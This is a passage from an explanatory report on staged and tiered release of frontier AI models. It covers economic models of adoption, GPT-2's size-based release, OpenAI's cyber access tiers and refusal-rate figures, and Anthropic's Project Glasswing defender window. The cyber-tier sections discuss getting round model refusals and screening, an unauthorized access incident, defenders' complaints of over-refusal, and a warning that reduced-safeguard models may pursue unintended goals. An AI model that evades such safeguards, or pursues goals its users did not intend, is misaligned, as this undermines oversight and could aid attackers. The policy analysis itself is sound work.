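Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that society learns by using the technology. His model has two periods, and society does not know at the start whether AI causes damage greater than its benefits. The chance of noticing the damage in the first period equals the share of AI adopted, so with full adoption society is sure to find out.

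If society can reverse the adoption, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

compared with never adopting AI. Here b is the benefit in each period, d is the damage if AI is harmful, μ is the probability that it is harmful, and δ is the weight on the second period. The last term contains no damage because society stops using AI if it turns out to be harmful.

In the running example, b is 8 and d is 110, so a dangerous release loses 102 overall. If two six-month periods count equally, the model is worth releasing at up to a 13.6% chance of danger, rather than 7.3%. The three-month trial in the previous section raised this limit to 23.9%, because a shorter trial leaves more time to use the results. These figures are illustrative.

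Gans can favour faster adoption because he assumes that society learns about a technology's effects only by adopting it, which Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume independent learning, in which society learns even while it waits, and they treat adoption as partly irreversible. Together, these assumptions favour delay for anyone inclined to adopt. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, which may differ from one harm to another. Gans notes that laboratory studies can miss effects that depend on how people adapt, such as students losing motivation when AI makes it harder to assess their work.

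Partial release does best in Gans's model when only use reveals the harm and nobody can undo the release. Suppose both conditions hold in the running example, there are two six-month periods, and harm grows in proportion to the number of users. At a 7.3% chance of danger, releasing to everyone and releasing to nobody are both worth 2. Releasing to half the users, and then to the rest if nothing has gone wrong after six months, is worth about 2.9, because the first half provide some of the evidence before the developer exposes the other half.

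With the same illustrative payoffs, the developer should begin with a partial release only if the chance of danger is between about 3.8% and 8.6%. It should release to everyone at once if the chance is lower, and not release at all if it is higher.

Gans's argument depends as much on his assumption that harm grows with adoption as on his assumption about learning. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he considers similar to the harms of earlier information technology. If one attacker can do all the damage, releasing a model to half of the users risks nearly the full harm, so his argument gives little support for using partial release to learn about weapons risks.

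### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Increases in scale are irreversible. The regulator doesn't know whether the technology is good or bad, what the firm has learned privately, or how much the firm cares about harm to others.

They find that the regulator should set a cap on the technology's scale at each date and adjust later caps as new evidence arrives. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own evidence. The firm may expand more slowly, and it pays no tax while it stays below the cap.

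The regulator can safely leave that choice to the firm because the model assumes that the firm is more willing to gamble than society. In the running example, which uses illustrative figures, a firm that received the whole gain of 8 but bore only a tenth of the loss of 102 would release at up to a 44% chance of danger, while society's limit is 7.3%. If such a firm holds back, it probably has a reason that society would share, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going too fast.

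Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know and every such preference it might have. If there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop protections, even when larger scale makes this harder.

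The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm, not about the technology. The regulator still maximises expected value using its own probability that the technology is dangerous. Two regulators who put that probability at 5% and 20% would set different caps, and they can't use the theorem to determine who is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), acknowledges some tension between averaging over one kind of uncertainty and preparing for the worst in the other. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

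None of these models includes a rival developer that might release the same capability first. In a review of the literature, Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points to separate models of racing in which rivals respond to each other. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

### A pilot or a small launch

A developer that gives a few users access might be running an experiment or just serving fewer customers. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) separates the two in a model of companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy AI fully, run a pilot, or wait to see how much the technology improves. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the company may be stuck with a system that soon becomes outdated. A pilot costs money and earns nothing, but it improves the company's ability to use AI, and the company can still decide against deployment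 afterwards.

In this model, a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns applies to a full deployment and is worth more than the pilot costs. Uncertainty alone does not justify a pilot. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers only the company's profits, not harm to others. For an AI release, the developer would have to count the pilot's expected harm as well as its cost.

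Suppose, in the running example, that the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the developer gives 7.3% of users access, and harm is proportional to the number of users. A small launch that keeps access at that level for the whole year is worth about 1.0, less than the 2 from restricting everyone. A three-month pilot at the same level is worth about 6.5 if it reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous and the developer then releases or restricts it accordingly. That is almost twice the 3.3 from a three-month trial with every user, because far fewer people face the danger during the pilot.

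But a small pilot may reveal much less than a trial with every user. If the chance of noticing danger equals the share of users, as in Gans's model, a pilot with 7.3% of users would miss almost 93% of dangerous models. After three months with no sign of danger, the chance of danger would still be about 19%, and the developer should restrict the model. The pilot would then be worth about 1.7, less than running no pilot. To be worthwhile, it would have to catch about 70% of dangerous models, assuming no false alarms. All these figures are illustrative. A developer can try to reach that rate with the same number of users by choosing people who will look for problems and by monitoring them closely.

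## Tiers of access and what each one teaches

A developer that widens access in steps can change who may use the model at each step. It can also hold back a stronger version, switch off some functions, tighten the safeguards or cap each customer's usage. OpenAI tried an early form of staged release in 2019, mainly by varying the model's size.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI made four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training. In 2019, it published the 124-million-parameter version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake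 news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI planned to use what it learned from each release when deciding about the next.

Between releases, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed fake news stories written by GPT-2. When the researchers hand-picked the most readable stories, people found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored around 75%, about the same as real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful evidence for the November decision because it suggested the largest model would add little to what people could already download.

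Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce ideologically consistent text. Retraining also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's own detector identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, but detectors trained on text from a small version did worse on text from a large one. A developer that starts with a weaker model therefore can't assume that defences built for it will work on a stronger one.

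OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, mostly among people with little technical skill, and this had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think media coverage of the launch prompted the discussion. They found no large-scale misuse but acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals could have been working undetected.

The builders of GROVER, a similar model, criticized the process at the time, arguing that releasing large models helps people defend against fake text. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the benefits but replied that release also enables misuse and that detectors make mistakes. OpenAI also couldn't control the pace. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, partly to show that they could. Each step was also irreversible. If the August release had gone badly, OpenAI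 could have withheld the 1.5-billion version, but it couldn't have recalled the 774-million one.

### From files to services

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, calls model size a very imprecise way to control use. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else. He thinks any developer that publishes a model has this problem, because users either know too little to run it or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the code it needed to generate responses. Users could still run the full chatbot if they found replacement code online, but otherwise they couldn't use it at all.

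Shevlane proposes instead that the developer keep the model on its own servers and let people send it requests. The developer can then set "use controls" on who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls that stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. OpenAI did this with GPT-3. It allowed customers to extract keywords from text, banned spam, and decided case by case about social media posts. It could monitor how customers used the model, block those who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

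This gives the company a lot of power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that publishing a model lets people use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. The first point depends on somebody setting those rules.

Keeping a model on a server also restricts access only while the weights stay there. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

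### Five things a developer can vary

With a hosted model, the developer can vary at least five things between stages.

| What the developer limits at first | Risk that this reduces | Evidence from the early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model size or version | Attackers getting the strongest abilities | How people use the weaker version, which may not predict how they will use the stronger one |
| Users | Attackers getting access at all | How useful the model is to legitimate users, but little about attackers |
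| Functions, such as retraining the model or letting it run code | Attackers using the most dangerous functions | How people use the other functions, and who asks for the missing ones |
| What the safeguards let through | Attackers getting harmful answers | How often the safeguards block legitimate work, and how people try to get round them |
| Amount of use | Attackers repeating an attempt until it works, or running many at once | What normal use looks like, which makes unusual accounts easier to spot |

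A cap on use can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success when each attempt is likely to fail. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, cutting an attacker from thirty attempts to five lowers the chance of at least one success from about 96% to 41%. The attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts, so it works best alongside identity checks.

The developer will learn more if it changes one thing at a time. If it admits ten times as many users and loosens its classifiers in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in suspicious requests. In practice, companies' higher tiers of access often combine different users, looser safeguards and a different model.

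### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can look the same whether the person wants to repair the code or break into a system that uses it, so safeguards that block attackers also block defenders. Under the programme, people who verify their identity can make some requests that the safeguards would otherwise stop. Individuals verify themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, 2026).

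In April, OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers. Customers in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI would learn very little from customers whose use of the model it can't see, such as those who have arranged for it to keep no record of their requests. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company may limit such customers' access.

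By August, the programme had two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without the separate programs that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to be better at tasks like finding unknown flaws.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version complied with a set of advanced requests, such as a request to bypass a login.

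| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures come from OpenAI's internal test, and TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says the outlet couldn't verify them. They show that removing the screening programs made almost no difference to the most sensitive requests, because the model itself still refused them.

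The figures measure willingness to help, not ability. OpenAI also ran ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, and Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. Ordinary customers therefore already have a model that can do much of what the restricted one can, and only its refusals and the screening programs stop them from using it that way. If someone finds a reliable way around both, the difference between the tiers largely disappears.

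OpenAI has since made the checks depend on the model as well as the user. By mid-November 2026, Blue users could get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra kept its standard safeguards for everyone below Red. According to OpenAI, organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber need separate approval even if they are in Red, and can connect only from internet addresses registered in advance.

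### One request at three levels

A security team that has patched a published flaw can check the patch most directly by reproducing the attack on a test system. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a request for this kind of test, involving a flaw in the web software React, to show how the company's access tiers differed that May.

When a user with ordinary access asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits a software flaw, the system flags the request or the model declines to write it. The model may offer safer help, such as a way to check which software versions have the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack code, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions for both.

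The team then asks the model to try the attack on a live server at a given address. GPT-5.5 refuses even for the verified defender and instead offers to help check systems that the team owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, builds a tool for attacking the live server and tests it on the local server.

In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5.5-Cyber doesn't check whether the team is allowed to attack the target server. OpenAI relies instead on vetting customers beforehand, monitoring, and a rule that customers may only test systems they own or have permission to test. If an approved customer breaks the rule, OpenAI may find out only after the attack.

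Ordinary access can show how often people ask for attack code and how many of them then apply for verification. The middle tier can show whether the code helps defenders finish their patches. At the top tier, OpenAI hopes a small group of partners will show where it needs tighter testing, verification or safeguards.

### Biology, and one model under two names

OpenAI used a similar approach in biology. In April 2026, it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-sciences research, to qualified business customers in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three requirements: an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in secure settings. In September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations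 worldwide, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Vetting organisations has an advantage over vetting individuals, since an employer can supervise its staff and may notice misuse that OpenAI would miss. But five months of use by American research organisations provides little evidence about what a novice working alone could do with the model, and in biology developers worry most about uplift to novices.

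Anthropic has released one model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. Because the underlying model is the same, tests of the less restricted version show roughly what people could do with the more restricted one if its safeguards failed. This is harder to learn from a tier that has its own specially trained model. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* points out that Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, fewer than OpenAI's tiers reach.

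### Why a quiet stage says little about misuse

Developers often describe early access as a way to learn before a wider release. Vetted users can show a developer where a model is useful and where it refuses too much. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complained of high refusal rates, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber addresses complaints about GPT-5.5-Cyber. But this feedback is one-sided, because legitimate users notice refusals that get in their way and have little reason to notice when the model helps too readily. A developer that relies on their complaints will tend to loosen its safeguards.

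Early users are a poor guide to misuse because the developer chose them for being unlikely to misuse the model. Suppose a stage has n users, a fraction a of them would attack someone if the model were dangerous, and the developer notices each attack with probability d. The chance that it notices at least one is

1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ

Suppose a developer has 5,000 users and a 50% chance of noticing each attack. (These figures are illustrative, like those in the running example.) If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the developer has about a 92% chance of noticing at least one attack. If vetting reduces attackers to one user in 100,000, that chance falls to 2.5%.

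In the running example, the developer begins with a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. A stage with unvetted users and no attacks would lower this to about 2%, well below the break-even probability of 7.3%. A stage with vetted users and no attacks would lower it only to 19.6%, so the developer should still not release the model to everyone. The better the vetting works, the less the developer learns from the absence of attacks. An attack by a vetted user would be much more informative, since it would show that the vetting had failed or that the developer had misjudged who was dangerous.

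The developer can partly solve this by paying some people in the early group to behave like attackers and checking whether its monitoring catches them. That would provide evidence about d, which an uneventful stage can't. Outsiders could also choose the early users, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to do this and bring in a wider range of uses. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But a board would probably exclude likely criminals too, so the early users' behavior would still reveal little about what criminals would do.

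### How vetting fails

Vetting can also let the wrong people in. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had found a technical error in its identity checks for Daybreak Blue. It removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or mention any misuse, so it's unclear how much harm, if any, the error caused.

Even a correct identity check establishes only who someone is. An approved person may later misuse the model, or a thief may take over the account. To make theft harder, OpenAI now requires individuals in the programme to register at least one physical security key with their account. According to OpenAI, its rules in June 2026 also barred approved customers from passing their access on to outsiders. But security companies in a separate partner programme can build the models into products for their own clients,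 TechRadar reports. OpenAI then depends partly on those companies to know who is using its models.

Some of the danger comes from the model rather than its users. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment, meaning a model may pursue something its user didn't intend. It advises customers to run these models in isolated environments, away from the open internet. A hospital's security team may pass every identity check and still give the model access to machines it shouldn't touch.

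### Whether small improvements need stages

Some people doubt that staged release matters much for a typical new model, which they argue is only slightly better than the last. If a developer tests thoroughly, leaves a safety margin and monitors use well, an early stage may add almost nothing. On this view, staging becomes important when developers do those things badly, or when models are so close to a dangerous threshold that a small improvement could enable a catastrophe.

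One reply to the sceptical argument is that it holds for models that add little and have no weaknesses that wider testing would reveal, but that staging also prevents the developer from publishing the weights straight away. It is also unclear whether improvements are still small. The sceptical argument dates from before 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, a jump that surprised the company.

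The sceptics are probably right about models that are far from any threshold. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a partial start was the best choice only if the chance of danger was between about 3.8% and 8.6%. But near a threshold, a small improvement in the model might raise that chance from 1% to 5%, and a partial start would then be the best choice. The developer should consider how close the model is to the threshold as well as how much it has improved.

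Sceptics still see some use for a modest form of staging, in which the developer first releases a frontier model without letting customers retrain it or connect it to powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model work through long tasks). The limit on scaffolding is hard to enforce because customers can write their own, but caps on use and close monitoring would prevent some violations, at least for the short time the developer needs to check for problems.

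## Giving defenders access first

A defender window is a period in which defenders have a capability and the general public does not. A developer learns little about misuse from an early release to vetted users, but those users can use the time to repair software that attackers would otherwise break into. In most of the earlier examples, waiting helped because new evidence arrived. A defender window can help even if the developer learns nothing, because the repairs reduce the harm that a dangerous model could do later.

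Defenders need extra time because they have more to do than attackers. A software company has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for customers to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw and a way to exploit it. The patch can also help the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed, and attack customers who haven't updated.

Security researchers usually tell the company about a flaw privately and publish the details later, typically after 90 days. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that this custom works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the company can patch it before somebody else finds it, and attackers need a while to turn the patch into an attack. AI weakens all three conditions. They report that the time from patch to attack has already fallen from days or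 weeks to hours. They propose giving defenders a head start by timing the model's release instead.

The running example shows how much repair a window has to achieve. Suppose defenders get three months of early access, the developer learns nothing about whether the model is dangerous, and everyone gets the model for the remaining nine months. If repairs cut the 12-month loss from a dangerous model from 100 to L, and p is the chance of danger, this plan is worth

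0.5 + 0.75 × [10(1 − p) − pL]

At a 5% chance of danger, an immediate and irreversible release is worth 4.5. The window does better if repairs remove more than about 17% of the harm. At a 20% chance of danger, the best alternative is permanent restriction, worth 2, and repairs have to remove more than 70% of the harm. If defenders can't manage that, the developer should keep the model restricted. (All these figures are illustrative.)

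Giving defenders access first depends on their being able to use it to build lasting protection. A software patch protects a computer for as long as the computer runs the patched software. A hospital with three months' early access to a biology model could probably do much less to protect its patients from a new pathogen.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the reasons. The company believed that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It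 also did not yet have safeguards that would block the model's most dangerous answers, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many other organisations rely on these partners' software, so one repair could protect a large number of people who never had access to the model.

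Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Maintainers patched both. For many flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that will let it prove later that it knew the details without revealing them now.

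Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published one of the more detailed accounts of using the model in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In time for Firefox 150, Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Over 100 people contributed code to the wider effort. Firefox releases in April contained 423 security fixes in total, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

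Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Comparing 22 with 271 probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mozilla also improved its methods. After the first flaws came in, it built its own system for directing models at particular files, testing what they found and discarding false reports. Mozilla credits its results to both better techniques and better models.

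It is also hard to say how many attacks the repairs prevented. A single serious flaw usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker has to get through several layers of protection. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was speed. It is unknown whether attackers would have found the same flaws first if Mozilla hadn't used the model.

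### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, and it published figures for each step from finding a serious flaw to fixing it.

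| Open-source flaws by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that they were real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed that they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws whose severity only the model had rated. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 1,596 flaws of all severities were reported to open-source maintainers and 97 patches were confirmed, about 6%.

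These figures make the repairs look slower than they were. Many maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, and Anthropic probably missed some patches that came without a public notice. But some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic concluded that finding flaws no longer held defenders back, and in June it said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing them.

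Companies repaired their own code faster. In three weeks, they patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Security, a product running Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. This suggests that defenders could have done much of the work without exclusive access to Mythos Preview, though Anthropic says public models miss the most sophisticated flaws. A developer that wants a short window may achieve more by paying people to review and write patches than by admitting more organisations that will report flaws to the same few volunteers.

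### A leak, and wider access

A small group gained access to Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from information in an earlier leak. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

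Even if this group did no harm, the leak weakens the assumption that attackers can't use the model during the window. Anthropic kept the weights, but the group got in through a contractor's systems. Admitting more defenders lets them repair more software, but it also gives attackers more ways to reach the model, because each organisation brings its own staff and suppliers.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's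 cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access.

A week later, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity work useful to both attackers and defenders. The public therefore got a Mythos-class model while access to its hacking abilities remained limited to defenders.

In August, Anthropic gave more defenders the benefits of Claude Mythos 5 without letting them instruct it directly. Business customers, for instance, could have it scan their code and suggest patches through Claude Security, but could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. That seems right for code that only the customer uses. But a list of unpatched flaws in widely used software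 would still help an attacker, so the protection partly depends on whose code customers can scan.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Landolt and colleagues use game theory to ask how long a defender window should last. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab first commits to a window length in weeks, and the other two respond. If the length is zero, both get the new model immediately. If it is longer, the defender gets the new model immediately, while the attacker uses the previous model until the window ends. The lab can also withhold the new model from both for the whole 48-week game.

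Every week, the defender and the attacker can each try one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or build one from a patch the defender has shipped. Shipping always works. Every other step succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player is using.

Each week the attacker uses an exploit, it does 1 unit of damage multiplied by the share of users who don't yet have a patch. That share falls steadily to zero over about nine weeks after the patch ships. Landolt and colleagues based this pace on a report in which software companies took an average of 63 days to fix flaws.

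They solve the game by backward induction. They begin with the last week and work out the best play for both sides in every possible situation. They then use those results to solve the week before, and continue back to the start. The attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, so each situation has a single value under best play. The lab repeats this for every possible window and picks the one with the highest payoff:

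U(W) = u(W) − cW

Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it counts damage and the defender's work as losses. The term c is the loss from withholding the model from the public for one more week.

When the attacker and defender both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's total losses fell only slightly, from 13.8 to 13.2 units. In one calibration, giving Mythos Preview to the defender while the attacker still had Claude Opus 4.6 lowered attack frequency to 0.26 and the defender's losses to about 9.5 units.

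The paper's success rates show where the advantage comes from. A step that has probability k of succeeding each week takes 1/k weeks on average, so adding up these times gives the average total for each side. The table leaves out exploits built from patches.

| Models in use | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on both sides | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
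| Claude Opus 4.6 on both sides | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview on both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview for the defender, Opus 4.6 for the attacker | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When the attacker and defender both have Mythos Preview, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the defender ships a patch. Giving the defender early access puts the defender slightly ahead, but users still need up to nine more weeks to install the patch.

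The table also suggests that the defender's longer series of steps, to which Landolt and colleagues attribute the rise in attacks, is only part of the explanation. The defender has the same number of steps with GPT-4o and still ships a patch first on average. The order reverses with newer models partly because, by their estimates, those models improved most at attacking. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the success rate for building an exploit rose 6.5-fold, while the rate for writing a patch rose about 3.4-fold. If models had improved as much at writing and testing patches, giving both sides a better model might have looked less harmful.

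### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues used a game with one flaw and varied the success rates at random, 150 times for each of four successive model releases. Giving the defender early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these draws, and the median best early-access window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks. In a game with two flaws, the best window was 24 weeks, and attack frequency fell from 0.34 to 0.27.

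Adding a second flaw doubled the recommended window, and Glasswing's partners were dealing with thousands. In the game, a single defender works on one flaw a week, but in reality many teams work at once and some are far more overloaded than others. There is no obvious way to scale the answer from two flaws to thousands.

Landolt and colleagues did not measure the success rates directly, but had five simulated security experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, estimate them from benchmark results. The 80% to 95% figure therefore reflects disagreement among the five, but not errors they all make. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how well models exploit real software, for example, all five estimates may be too high.

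Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they found the range of costs in which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game, and chose a value within it, c = 0.05. A week's delay then counts a twentieth as much as a week of attacks on one flaw that nobody has patched. At this value, the 24-week window has a delay cost of 1.2 units and gives the defender 3.5. They acknowledge that the window's length depends partly on their choice of c, and say that the game identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. For the Mythos Preview release, having some window was best at every cost they examined, so the case for a window is stronger than the case for any particular length.

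The game also leaves out leaks and rival developers. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about 20 weeks after the Glasswing announcement, and in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. By then, at least some of the attackers' disadvantage had gone, whatever Anthropic did with its own model.

One result does fit what happened in Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues found that the abilities to test and write patches mattered most to the defender's losses, ahead of the ability to find flaws.

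### Making defenders use the time

Early access does little good if defenders delay their repairs. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how legal liability affects this delay. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, and the attacker needs to find only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time to search and make repairs before an attack can begin. How hard the bank works depends on its liability, which is the share of the harm it has to pay for.

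Gans finds that, even with a window, partial liability can be better than full liability, which makes the bank pay for all the harm. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly, the attacker also hurries, and the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. With a longer window, the best level of liability is the same or higher, because the bank can respond to the stronger incentive while the attacker is still shut out. In the main version of the model, full liability becomes best if the window is long enough.

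Delay also keeps the model from everyone else. When the window and the level of liability are chosen together, the result can be withholding the model, giving defenders access first or releasing it at once, depending on how much is lost through delay. The more valuable general access is, the stronger the case for a shorter window with weaker liability. If a model makes searching easier for both sides, staged access is the better choice in more cases, but the window doesn't necessarily need to be longer. Gans derives these policy results for cases where the bank's software has few flaws to begin with, so they may not carry over to neglected systems.

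Slow repair is a reason for a longer window, but it also makes the window less worthwhile. In the running example, whose figures are illustrative, suppose there is a 20% chance of danger, defenders remove half of the remaining harm every month during the window, and repairs stop when it ends. The best window is then about four and a half months, and the plan is worth 5.2. If defenders instead need three months to remove half, the best window is about eight months, but the plan is worth just under 3, not much better than the 2 from permanent restriction.

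Liability probably works better on a bank than on volunteers who maintain free software, because a bank can hire more engineers and the volunteers might quit. Anthropic's August plan instead offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source projects.

### Who counts as a defender

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after the Glasswing announcement, it took the opposite position on who should get such tools. It preferred to admit as many legitimate defenders as it could verify, and said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

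Anthropic's choice to start with about 50 partners makes sense if a few organisations maintain much of the software that everyone else uses. Anthropic can also watch a short list of partners more closely. Vasilios Mavroudis, an AI-safety researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argues that giving everyone equal access could help attackers first, according to Nature's *Too dangerous to release*. OpenAI's method reaches defenders Anthropic would never have thought to invite, but it also gives attackers more chances to pass as defenders.

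Small organisations benefit from Glasswing when they install the partners' patches. It doesn't help them with software they wrote themselves, and if they update slowly, a new patch can put them in more danger by showing attackers where the flaw is. They are also worse off if partners keep their findings secret. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Amodei that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic loosened its limits on what partners could share outside the programme (Quartz, 2026).

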